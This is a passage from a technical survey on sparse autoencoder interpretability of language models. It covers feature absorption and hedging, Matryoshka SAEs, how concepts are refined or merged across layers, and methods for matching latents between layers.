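The absorption rate rose with SAE width and fell with L0. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including those trained for the paper on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper describes the metric as an underestimate because it doesn't count parent latents that fire weakly or cases where several latents share the absorption.

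The average absorption rate showed no obvious trend with depth across layers 0 to 17. Later layers were excluded because attention has by then moved the letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the word's own token has little effect. The letters absorbed vary widely between SAEs, so SAEs at two neighbouring layers could have the same average rate but differ in whether they absorb "starts with S".

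### Hedging in a dictionary that is too narrow

Without the child latent in the table, the parent latent mixes in some of the child feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and child with the same frequencies as above. The latent's direction in both the encoder and the decoder was mostly $f_1$ but included about a quarter as much $f_2$.

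The reconstruction error explains the mixture. Suppose the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and leave out the SAE's constant term. The error is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{\text{both}}}{p_{\text{alone}}}$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{\text{alone}}$ the probability that the parent is alone. With 0.05 and 0.20, the child's share is 0.24 of the parent's, close to the quarter that the researchers found. The mixture adds a little error on the many inputs with the parent alone and removes almost half of it on inputs with both, so the average squared error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a pure one.

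Hedging requires only that two features be correlated. When the features tended to occur together, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty. A strong penalty prevented this, because mixing them makes the latent fire more often. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't change this. The latent didn't mix independent features.

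To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along the directions of the new latents, which take over features that the old ones had mixed in. The measure subtracts the shift along random directions. It uses only the decoder because absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged. In one trial with a single added latent, the new latent responded to CSS links in web pages. The old latent whose decoder lost the most of the new latent's direction had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files.

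At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and some remained at 65,536. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. The average amount of hedging did not differ much between layers.

### When an optimal dictionary can keep a hierarchy

These faults might suggest poor training, but Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that the objective itself forces them. The argument concerns an idealized dictionary with an L1 penalty and freely chosen activations, without an encoder to compute them. At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss, and this restricts how latents may relate to each other. For latents 1 and 2, with an angle $\theta$ between their decoder directions, the condition is

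$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \Big[\min_{z_1 = 0} \tilde z_2,\; \max_{z_1 = 0} \tilde z_2\Big], \qquad \tilde z_2 = \frac{z_2}{\operatorname{mean}(z_2)} - 1$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the inputs on which latent 1 is inactive. The rescaled activation $\tilde z_2$ is $-1$ when latent 2 is inactive. If latent 2 has the same activation whenever it fires, and it fires on a fraction $q$ of inputs, $\tilde z_2$ is $1/q - 1$ when it fires.

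In Dorrell's example of a hierarchy, latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so the interval is the single point $-1$. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, meaning the two directions are identical. So an optimal dictionary can't represent a strict hierarchy as two separate latents, however different their directions are.

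With absorption, "dog" fires only for dogs that aren't labradors. When "dog" is off, "labrador" is sometimes on and sometimes off. The interval runs from $-1$ to $1/q - 1$, so any angle is allowed as long as $q$ is at most one half. A complete split into breeds also passes, because its latents never fire together either. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a split in which one category is "none of the others".

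The condition depends on which combinations occur, not how often, so a few examples with "labrador" but not "dog" would widen the interval and, on this test, allow two separate latents. The toy model with 5% exceptions still showed partial absorption. This is possible because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and real SAEs have encoders that the theory leaves out. A related condition covers features that have no latent. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, which is called hedging. At the other extreme of width, Dorrell notes that a dictionary with one latent for every data point is optimal, so the objective doesn't favour stopping at the concepts a person would recognize.

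An SAE trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small passed the pairwise test on its own layer, with no violations among 14 million pairs. When the same SAE was applied to activations from other layers, violations increased with distance from layer 8. An SAE trained at one of those layers would probably need to arrange some of its latents differently to pass the test there. We can't tell from the number of violations whether the model has added new distinctions or only changed the strength and overlap of old ones.

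### Matryoshka SAEs

If the objective produces absorption, a different objective may prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first $m_1$ latents, the next the first $m_2$, and so on, and the loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

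where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss has a further term that keeps latents from going unused, and BatchTopK supplies the sparsity.) Suppose the smallest dictionary has the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the parent is silent on "short", the squared error there is 2. If it fires, the error is 1. A gap in the parent now has a cost that the child latent can't make up for.

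In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the names, but its general latent still fired on them. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE used an average of one latent for each first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

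The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%, and training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) report about 1.25 times the usual time per training step for their version. They also found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations better than ordinary SAEs from which they had pruned the less important latents, but were less interpretable.

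Hedging is a more serious problem for comparisons between layers. The inner dictionaries are narrow, so Chanin and colleagues expect their latents to mix in correlated features, and they saw this in a toy model with one parent and three children. Absorption adds a negative amount of each child to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive amount, so the researchers tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner loss a smaller weight. At a weight of 0.25, the toy SAE was nearly perfect. On Gemma 2 2B, moderate weights improved several benchmark scores, but no single weight can balance the two effects for every parent and its children. Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Matryoshka SAEs for two layers come from two runs, so a broad latent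 in one may have no counterpart in the other.

### What the two effects look like between layers

Suppose that two layers represent "starts with S" and "short" in exactly the same way, with the frequencies used above. The earlier layer's dictionary has a separate latent for each, but in the later layer's dictionary the "short" latent has absorbed the parent. Relative to the earlier parent, the later parent has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.8, as if the concept had become more specific. The correlation between the two parents is 0.87, below Balcells and colleagues' threshold of 0.95. The later "short" latent covers the remaining fifth of the earlier parent's inputs, so the two later latents together look like a clean split between layers, even though the model's representation is the same in both.

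In an example of hedging, two features are each present on 10% of tokens and occur together on 8%. The earlier dictionary has a latent for each feature, but the later one has room for only one latent. Without the constant term, a latent for just one of the features leaves an average squared error of 0.10, while a latent halfway between them leaves 0.02. The halfway latent fires on the 12% of tokens that have either feature, so the two earlier latents appear to have merged into a broader one.

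| Later latent | Compared with | Necessity | Sufficiency | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent after absorption | Earlier parent | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Child after absorption | Earlier parent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Hedged latent | Either earlier latent | 0.83 | 1 | 0.71 |

Matching latents by decoder cosine partly protects against the first illusion, because the parent's direction hasn't moved. But it can also introduce a split. The absorbed child has a cosine of 0.71 with both the earlier parent and the earlier child, so a method that links each latent to its nearest predecessor could attach it to either. The real "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the letter's probe direction, so such a method would probably still link it to an earlier "short" latent if there was one.

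Absorption and hedging can also produce the opposite appearances. If absorption is stronger in the earlier layer's dictionary, a latent seems to broaden with depth, and if hedging is stronger there, one latent seems to split into two.

Using the same width and L0 at every layer doesn't rule out these effects. A later layer may have more features to represent, which would make a dictionary of the same size narrower relative to them and hedging more likely. The first-letter latents in the later half of Gemma 2 2B also worked best at a higher L0 than those in the earlier half. An L0 of 50 at every layer would be at the top of the best range for the early layers and at the bottom of the best range for the late ones, where latents tend to miss more cases. If that holds for other concepts, general latents would tend to narrow with depth across SAEs with the same L0, even if the model kept the concepts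 unchanged.

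## Refinement and merging by the model between layers

Unlike absorption and hedging, refinement is a change in the activations themselves, so its definition shouldn't depend on latents at all.

### A definition based on readability

Take the word "lamb", which can mean an animal or a meat. Let $Y$ be the sense on a given token and $r$ the residual-stream vector there. A layer refines the concept if $Y$ is easier to read from $r$ after the layer than before it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to measure this. They fix a family $V$ of permitted predictors, here linear classifiers, and define the usable information about $Y$ as

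$$I_V(r \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid r)$$

where $H_V(Y \mid r)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach from $r$, and $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without $r$. For two equally common senses, $H_V(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the best classifier is 60% sure on every token and right 60% of the time, the usable information is 0.03 bits. At 90% it is 0.53 bits.

Linear classifiers are a reasonable choice because attention heads and MLP neurons also begin with linear readings of the stream. Refinement at layer $i$ then means that $I_V(r^{(i)} \to Y)$ is clearly higher than $I_V(r^{(i-1)} \to Y)$ on tokens where the concept applies, or that the difference between the senses makes up a much larger part of the stream. This can happen in three ways:

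| Form of refinement | Distinction before the layer | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Added context | Effectively absent at this token, present in earlier tokens | Attention |
| Reformatting | Present at this token, but only a nonlinear classifier can read it | Usually the MLP |
| Amplification | Linearly readable, but small relative to the rest of the vector | Attention or the MLP |

Amplification needs the clause about size because lengthening a direction alone doesn't improve a linear classifier, which could use a larger weight instead. But the model's later layers have fixed weights and normalize the vector before using it, so a difference that makes up more of the vector affects them more.

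### Why an MLP can't add information

Write $r'$ for a token's vector after attention. The MLP then produces

$$r = r' + \text{MLP}(r')$$

and $r'$ completely determines the result. If two tokens have the same $r'$, they also have the same $r$, however different the surrounding texts are. In terms of Shannon's mutual information, the data processing inequality gives $I(Y; r) \le I(Y; r')$. Attention isn't limited in this way at a single token, because its output also depends on the vectors at earlier tokens. Two identical vectors for "lamb" can therefore differ after attention if different words came before them.

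Across the whole text, even attention adds no information, since the input tokens determine every activation. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that the vectors of BERT, an earlier language model, hold the same information about any task as the original sentence but are much more useful in practice. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) had already motivated linear probes on the grounds that information can't grow from layer to layer but linear separability can. Xu and colleagues show that the data processing inequality doesn't apply to usable information, because computation can create it.

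A small example shows how an MLP does this. Suppose the vector at an adjective contains two numbers. One, $a$, is $-1$ if "not" comes before the adjective and $+1$ otherwise. The other, $b$, is $+1$ for a favourable adjective and $-1$ for an unfavourable one. The phrase as a whole is favourable when the two numbers have the same sign, as in "not bad". If all four combinations are equally common, a linear classifier on $a$ and $b$ has no usable information about this, because its log loss is lowest when it ignores both numbers. Two MLP neurons are enough to change that:

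$$\max(0,\, a + b) + \max(0,\, -a - b) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the signs match} \\ 0 & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

When the MLP writes this sum along a new direction, a linear classifier can detect whether the phrase is favourable. The MLP must be nonlinear for this to help, because every linear classifier on a linear MLP's output is equivalent to one on its input.

The claim that attention adds information also needs a qualification, because attention layers after the first might add none in Shannon's sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that different prompts lead to different hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the conditions for this result hold for GPT-2. A model cut off after an early layer is also a transformer, so the result presumably applies there too. One round of attention might then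 leave a trace of every earlier word at each token. Later attention layers would still make faint traces usable, which is why the definition relies on readability.

### Adding context to an ambiguous word

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that do this. They used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which only the adjective indicates the sense. For each layer of several Pythia models, they measured how well the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors predicted people's ratings of how related its meanings were. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model, the distance at layer 3 of 6 predicted the ratings best, explaining 15% of their variance.

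Two heads in that layer attended strongly from the noun to the adjective, and this attention grew during training as the model's performance improved. The researchers disabled the heads by setting their query and key weights to zero. Across training checkpoints, this lowered the explained variance by about 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer, with the largest effect at layer 3 itself. The result links the addition of context to a known layer. But the measure is indirect, because a word sense can be linearly readable and still barely affect the cosine distance.

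One of the two heads was also less specialized than it seemed. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", so it may usually carry over the preceding word, whatever that is. In Pythia-410M, which explained 52% of the variance, disabling six promising heads had an effect about a thirtieth as large. At the best layer, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from the controls. Other heads probably supply the same context, so removing any single head, or even any single layer, may not undo the refinement in a larger model.

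Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used SAEs on GPT-2 small to check whether the most active latent on a word changed when the word's sense changed. It changed more often from about layer 6 onwards. At layer 4, it changed more often in the attention output than in the MLP output or the residual stream. They conclude that word senses become distinct gradually with depth and that attention contributes to this.

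This is weak evidence of refinement. Minegishi and colleagues warn that latents firing at random would score extremely well on this measure, and the attention latents changed more often when the sense stayed the same. Widening the dictionary at a fixed layer also improved overall accuracy on their test, until it levelled off at about 64 latents per dimension. Scores on the test therefore depend on the dictionary as well as the model.

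### Assembling words from pieces

Words that reach the model in several tokens give clearer evidence, because researchers can control exactly what is at each position. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token and split them into several. They scored each split by the cosine similarity, at layer 30 of 32, between the vector at the last token and the vector for the intact word. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

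The last token is "or" in both cases, so that position can't distinguish the two words until attention brings in the first piece. The researchers copied one component's output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, then measured how far the final vector moved towards "poor". Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap, the most of any single component. On a measure that also works for ordinary phrases, the same operation closed about 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". If SAEs at these layers captured this change, a latent for the token "or" would be replaced by latents for "poor", "error" and other words ending in that piece, and the split would come from the model.

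To isolate the MLP, Busigin and Pinter compared split words that share their first piece. "Folder", split into "fo" and "lder", scored 0.94 for similarity to the intact word, while "food", split into "fo" and "od", scored 0.51. Layer 1's attention writes almost the same vector in both runs, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. All the information needed is already at the last position when the MLP acts, so this is a good candidate for reformatting. However, the score doesn't measure linear readability, and removing the MLP's output at this layer lowered it only from 0.95 to 0.78, so some of the MLP's contribution could be amplification.

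*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes MLP layers as where the model retrieves whole-word representations. Busigin and Pinter reject the idea of a discrete lookup because the score changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output. But scaling a retrieved vector would also change the score smoothly. Varying the MLP's input would better test whether the MLP switches abruptly from one stored word to another.

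### Three kinds of merging

Joining the pieces of a word also merges different inputs. "Advanced" can be given as one token or as "ad" and "vanced", and Llama2-7B's predictions for the next token are nearly the same in both cases. The split into "advance" and "d" doesn't merge with them, and the model instead predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

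Let $c_i$ be the direction for one variant, such as a particular way of dividing a word, and $p$ the direction for what the variants have in common. A broad latent could replace several narrow ones in any of these cases:

| Kind of merge | Activation before | Activation after | Variant still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common category | $c_i$ | $p + c_i$ | Yes |
| Erasure | $p + c_i$ | $p$ | No |
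| Dictionary only | $p + c_i$ | $p + c_i$ | Yes, as before |

A model can also compute the category and erase the variants in the same layer. If only the dictionary merges the variants, hedging may be the cause.

Computing a common category doesn't always make new information readable. If the variants have perpendicular directions and never occur together, a classifier along the sum of the $c_i$ can already detect the category, and adding $p$ only amplifies it. The change is larger when membership depends on a combination, such as "ad" followed by "vanced". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which attention brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge" and an MLP combines them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

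Assembling a word from its tokens may also erase information about those tokens. Busigin and Pinter cite earlier work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the last token of a multi-token word loses information about the preceding tokens in early layers. The high scores for successful splits don't show whether that loss is complete, because a cosine similarity of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the vector's squared length in other directions, which is enough to hold a readable trace of the pieces.

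Even when a variant is no longer readable at one position, it may still be available elsewhere in the model. The vector at "po" remains when the model assembles "poor" at the next token, and a later attention layer can retrieve the missing information from it again. If hidden states determine the prompt, strict erasure never happens. A workable definition of erasure is that usable information about the variant falls to almost nothing at that position, and later computation there no longer depends on it.

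A fall in the distance between two vectors is not enough to show that a model has erased the difference between them. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the same word in two contexts in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In GPT-2, the average cosine distance for words with unrelated meanings rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in the middle, then fell to 0.17. Yet the predictions read from those vectors differed most in the late layers. The other two models followed the same pattern, except that the distance rose at Qwen's final layer.

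A growing shared component could explain this. Write the two vectors as $m + \delta/2$ and $m - \delta/2$, with $m$ perpendicular to $\delta$, and suppose both have length 1 and their cosine distance is 0.40. Doubling $m$ reduces the distance to 0.12, although $\delta$ hasn't changed and a linear classifier can separate the vectors as easily as before. Training an SAE on vectors rescaled to a standard length would then be less likely to produce separate latents for the two uses, and they would appear to merge.

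Scott and colleagues also swapped the vectors between contexts. In late layers, about 95% of the top ten predictions followed the swapped vector. This confirms that the difference survives, but that is almost inevitable close to the output, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. The study is less informative about where the model settles a word's sense. In one of its example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", the word that fixes the sense of "bank" is "river", which comes later. Attention in these models reads only from the current and earlier tokens, so nothing at "bank" can reflect "river".

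A latent can also fade and come back. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained SAEs with only 512 latents, one active per input, on individual layers of Pythia-12B. They then applied each SAE to the other layers, whose activations it wasn't trained on. Latents from the earliest layers were much less active in the middle of the model but partly recovered at the end. This pattern is a reason not to assume that the model has erased information when a latent disappears, but it doesn't show how the model kept or restored that information.

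### Gradual construction

All this assumes that each change happens within a single layer. A rival view is that models build most features gradually across layers, so a concept doesn't divide at any one layer. This is plausible because each layer's update is small. If so, the SAEs for the layers in between would have to describe half-built features, which might not correspond to anything a person could name.

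*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models. At each layer, a concept's direction was the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, those that expressed the concept and those that didn't. Henry divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where the two groups were furthest apart. The direction turned so far within a region that the cosine between the directions at its start and end averaged 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have left it at about 0.97. Most concepts had more than one region, and no single region accounted for the whole signal.

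These results show that concept directions keep changing with depth, but not that distinctions emerge gradually. Each concept has about two regions on average, and together they cover the whole model, so many regions span a large number of layers. The cosine between the directions at a region's two ends would be just as low if the entire change in direction had happened in one layer. Henry also compares a concept's presence with its absence, so the experiment doesn't track how a concept divides into narrower ones.

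Busigin and Pinter compared how quickly twelve models assemble words from their pieces. In models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention heads direct access to the distance between tokens, word assembly was 80% complete within one to five layers. In models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, it took five to ten. Longer words also needed more layers. In Llama2-7B, two-piece words reached 80% by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. So the change is fairly abrupt in some models and gradual in others, at least for this task. GPT-2 learns absolute positions, so a comparison of its neighbouring layers could easily include a word that is only partly assembled.

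When construction is gradual, the definition still applies over a span of layers if we compare the usable information at its two ends. An SAE can make this gradual change look abrupt. As with the missing features considered earlier, a separate latent for a difference of squared length $s$ lowers the loss only when $s$ exceeds the penalty $\lambda$. If the difference grows by 0.1 in length at each layer, then after $k$ layers $s = (0.1k)^2$. A separate latent first lowers the loss at the fourth layer when $\lambda = 0.1$, and at the sixth when $\lambda = 0.3$. The model has refined the concept in both cases, but the layer where the split appears depends on the SAE's training.

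### Borderline cases

How early a refinement occurs depends on which classifiers are allowed. A classifier that could multiply $a$ by $b$ would classify "not bad" correctly before the MLP, so the refinement would be attributed to the attention layer that brought in "not". Linear classifiers match how the model's components read the stream, but a later MLP is nonlinear and could use the information even if a linear classifier could not yet read it.

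The definition above also counts mere copying as added context. If attention only copies "marinated" to the position of "lamb", a linear classifier can still learn that this adjective goes with meat. A stricter definition would require "marinated", "roast" and "minted" to move the vector in a common direction. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to express the difference. The classifier would receive a baseline, such as the identity of the adjective, and only what the model's representation contributes beyond that baseline would count, so copying alone would contribute nothing.

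A layer can also move a distinction to a new direction without making it easier to read, which could be mistaken for refinement. Laptev and colleagues call a latent "newborn" when its decoder direction has a close match in the current layer's MLP or attention output but none in the previous residual stream. A layer that rewrote an old distinction along a new direction would also produce a newborn latent.

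Finally, a distinction may become readable without the model using it. Attention heads that copy the preceding word do so whether or not it matters, and some of what they copy will happen to separate the cases of a concept. This counts as refinement because the definition concerns what is available to later layers. A stricter definition, which required the model to treat the cases differently, would also need evidence of an effect on later computation.

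## Splits and merges observed between layers

If a model refines or merges concepts from layer to layer, some trace of this should appear in dictionaries trained on successive layers. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 matched latents across all the layers of a model. None of them set out to count splits, and the same split would look different under each matching rule:

| Study | Matching rule | How a split would appear | How a merge would appear |
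|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | Correlation of at least 0.95 | One latent vanishes and several appear | Several latents vanish and one appears |
| Balcells and colleagues | Necessity or sufficiency near 1 | One earlier latent has a necessity near 1 for several later ones | Several earlier latents have a sufficiency near 1 for one later latent |
| *Mechanistic Permutability* | One partner for each latent | One child gets the parent and the others get leftover partners | One parent gets the merged latent and the others get leftover partners |
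| Laptev and colleagues | Nearest earlier latent by decoder cosine | Several later latents share a predecessor | The merged latent keeps only one predecessor |

### Latents that vanish and appear

Balcells and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small, using one SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream entering each of its 12 layers. They compared more than six billion pairs of latents in adjacent layers. At a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the latents appeared or vanished at each layer, and the share rose to about 80% in the later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the residual stream.

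At least some of this turnover comes from the threshold. An experimenter chose it by looking at random pairs of latents near a candidate value, judging from GPT-3.5's descriptions whether the two meant the same thing, and moving the threshold up or down accordingly. The same paper warns that these descriptions are often wrong. GPT-3.5 described one latent for the word "pad" as being about cushioning, which made it seem unlike a latent in the next layer that correlates with it at 0.99. Such mistakes make equivalent latents look different, which would push the threshold up and inflate the number of vanished latents.

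A threshold of 0.95 also prevents a parent from matching two separate children. When the children never fire together, each accounts for a separate share of the parent's squared activation. For sparse latents, their squared correlations with the parent therefore add up to about 1 at most:

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 \lesssim 1$$

Two children with a correlation of 0.95 would bring the sum to 1.8. Lower thresholds leave room for more:

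| Correlation threshold | Most children that can reach it |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 25 |

Balcells and colleagues also counted neighbours at lower correlation thresholds. A substantial number of latents had more than ten neighbours only at thresholds of 0.2 or below. Some of these latents may be parents with many children, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak evidence of that, because two equally common latents that share only a fifth of their tokens also have a correlation of about 0.2.

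The counts also lack a baseline. SAEs that differ only in their random seed don't learn identical latents, so some latents would vanish and others appear even if a layer changed nothing. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds, at the same threshold, would show how many latents this affects.

### Links among several latents

Necessity and sufficiency can reveal relationships that a high correlation threshold misses. Balcells and colleagues looked for later latents that had a few earlier neighbours with a necessity or sufficiency of at least 0.999. If two earlier latents meet the necessity threshold, the later latent almost never fires unless both do, as with an AND gate. For instance, a latent for Estonia had two earlier neighbours that respond to Baltic place names. If two earlier latents meet the sufficiency threshold, the later latent almost always fires when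 either does, as with an OR gate.

The comparison with logic gates is only partly accurate. Suppose two earlier latents fire together on 500 tokens, and a later latent fires on 50 of those tokens and nowhere else. Both necessities are 1, but a real AND gate would also fire on the other 450 tokens. Similarly, an OR-like latent may fire on many tokens where neither of its earlier neighbours fires.

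Depth-wise merging would be expected to produce an OR-like link, but such a link can also appear when the model has merged nothing. For example, the hedged latent in the earlier example also has a sufficiency of 1 with both latents it replaces. An AND-like link could arise similarly if one dictionary has latents for "blue" and "square" and the next has one for "blue square". The paper's examples all lie between layers 0 and 4, where GPT-2 is probably still combining tokens into words, so some of them may reflect a change in the model, although necessity and sufficiency can't confirm this.

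A similar search could find splits by looking for earlier latents that have a necessity near 1 for several later ones. Balcells and colleagues did something similar with community detection, which divides a network into groups whose members have unusually strong links to each other. Some groups were chains with one similar latent per layer. In others, a general latent was followed by latents that detect the same token in mutually exclusive contexts. For example, a general latent for "evidence" was followed by a later one for evidence in court.

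These groups are the closest the study comes to showing splitting between layers, but they are selected examples, and Balcells and colleagues don't say how common they are. The researchers suggest comparing the decoder directions of general and specific latents to find out how latents specialize. In the three groups they show in most detail, latents in the same layer had decoder cosines of at least 0.75. Child latents with directions $p + r\,c_i$ have a cosine of 0.75 when their shared part, $p$, makes up three quarters of their squared length. Balcells and colleagues note that the groups resemble the clusters Bricken and colleagues found within a single layer. Dictionary width caused the splitting there, so a group of similar latents is not a sign that the model has split a concept.

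### Ablation tests

Two latents can be correlated without one affecting the other, so Balcells and colleagues also tested some pairs by intervention. They set the earlier latent to zero, rebuilt the residual stream from the remaining latents and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error. They then ran the next layer and measured the average change in the later latent. They tested 1,100 pairs for each similarity measure, drawing ten at random from each of ten similarity ranges at each of the 11 steps between layers.

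More similar pairs had larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. Redundancy may explain part of this. If two earlier latents often fire together and either can make a later one fire, removing one leaves the other in place, so this OR-like link is hard to confirm by removing one latent at a time. The researchers also compared raw changes in activation, which may have weakened the relationship because the largest activation varies widely between latents.

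A clear effect would show that the parent influences the child, but not whether the model or the dictionary caused the split. A child with direction $p + c_i$ responds to the parent's direction $p$ whether the model has just added $c_i$ or $c_i$ was already present and only the later dictionary has a latent for it.

### The search for vanished latents

A latent may have no match in the next layer because the model has removed the feature, or because the next SAE fails to represent it. In the second case, the feature should appear in that SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the next layer's error, $e = x' - \hat{x}'$, lay along the vanished latent's decoder direction. They found no sign of the vanished latents in the error and concluded that these features probably no longer exist downstream, possibly because they have split or merged.

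The result makes it less likely that the next SAE simply missed these features. But the error contains only what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it is also empty when other latents carry the old direction. In the notation used earlier, suppose the next layer's activation is $x' = p + c_i$:

| What happened to the parent direction $p$ | Amount of $p$ in the stream | Amount of $p$ in the error |
|---|---|---|
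| The next SAE missed it | 1 | 1 |
| Children along $p + c_i$ carry it | 1 | 0 |
| The model erased it | 0 | 0 |

The test can't tell the last two cases apart. The weekday latent is an example of the middle case, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also describes for dictionaries on a single layer. Measuring $p$ in the residual stream itself would distinguish the middle case from erasure.

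The test also leaves out clean splits, even though the researchers offer splitting as one explanation for its result. It covers only vanished latents, defined as those whose necessity is below 0.4 for every latent in the next layer. In a clean split, each child fires only where the parent did, so the parent's necessity is 1 for every child and it doesn't count as vanished. Latents that merge can still be included. For example, if three equally common latents that never fire together merge into one, each has a necessity of one third for the merged latent.

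### One-to-one matching

SAE Match, the method in *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), compares SAE weights without running any text. It assumes that two layers have much the same latents in a different order. To recover the order, it looks for the permutation $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j \lVert d_j^{(A)} - d_{\pi(j)}^{(B)} \rVert^2$$

where $d_j^{(A)}$ and $d_{\pi(j)}^{(B)}$ are decoder directions in the two layers. The full method adds a similar term for the encoders. It also multiplies each decoder direction by the activation at which its latent starts to fire. These firing thresholds grow with depth, as the residual stream does, so the scaling makes the comparison reflect the size of the activations as well as their direction.

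A permutation gives every latent exactly one partner, so if a parent latent splits into three children, two of them must be matched with leftover latents from the earlier layer. The researchers interpret a large difference between partners as a sign that no similar latent exists, so those two children would probably look new. They acknowledge that some latents clearly don't match one to one.

Tests of the method used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents. GPT-4o mini rated the descriptions of each pair of matched latents as the same, possibly the same, or different. Hardly any pairs were rated the same in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. From there, similarity between matched latents declined gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers.

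The researchers also skipped a layer and used the matched latents to predict its output. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced accuracy only slightly. However, in the later layers, keeping the previous layer's SAE reconstruction worked about as well. The small drop in accuracy shows that neighbouring layers are similar, but it is poor evidence that individual matches are correct.

The researchers' main explanation for the poor early matches is that L0 varied between SAEs of the same width:

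| Layer | L0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 102 |
| 1 | 108 |
| 2 | 141 |
| 3 | 59 |
| 4 | 125 |
| 5 to 24 | 68 to 83 |
| 25 | 116 |

The average latent's firing rate, which is L0 divided by width, falls from 0.86% of tokens at layer 2 to 0.36% at layer 3, then rises to 0.76% at layer 4. On average, latents must therefore become much narrower and then broader again, regardless of what the model does. Absorption probably contributes, since it is more common at low L0. The SAE at layer 3 appears to be the one in which Chanin and colleagues found that the "short" latent had absorbed "starts with S", judging by its layer, width and L0.

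The matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better when the researchers switched to SAEs with more similar L0, so comparisons between layers should control for L0 as well as width. Uneven L0 can't fully explain the poor matching, because L0 is steady from layer 5 while matching remained poor up to layer 10. The researchers also suspect that latents in early layers respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions harder to compare. Matched latents in those layers did sometimes fire together even though their descriptions differed, which supports this explanation.

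### Flow graphs

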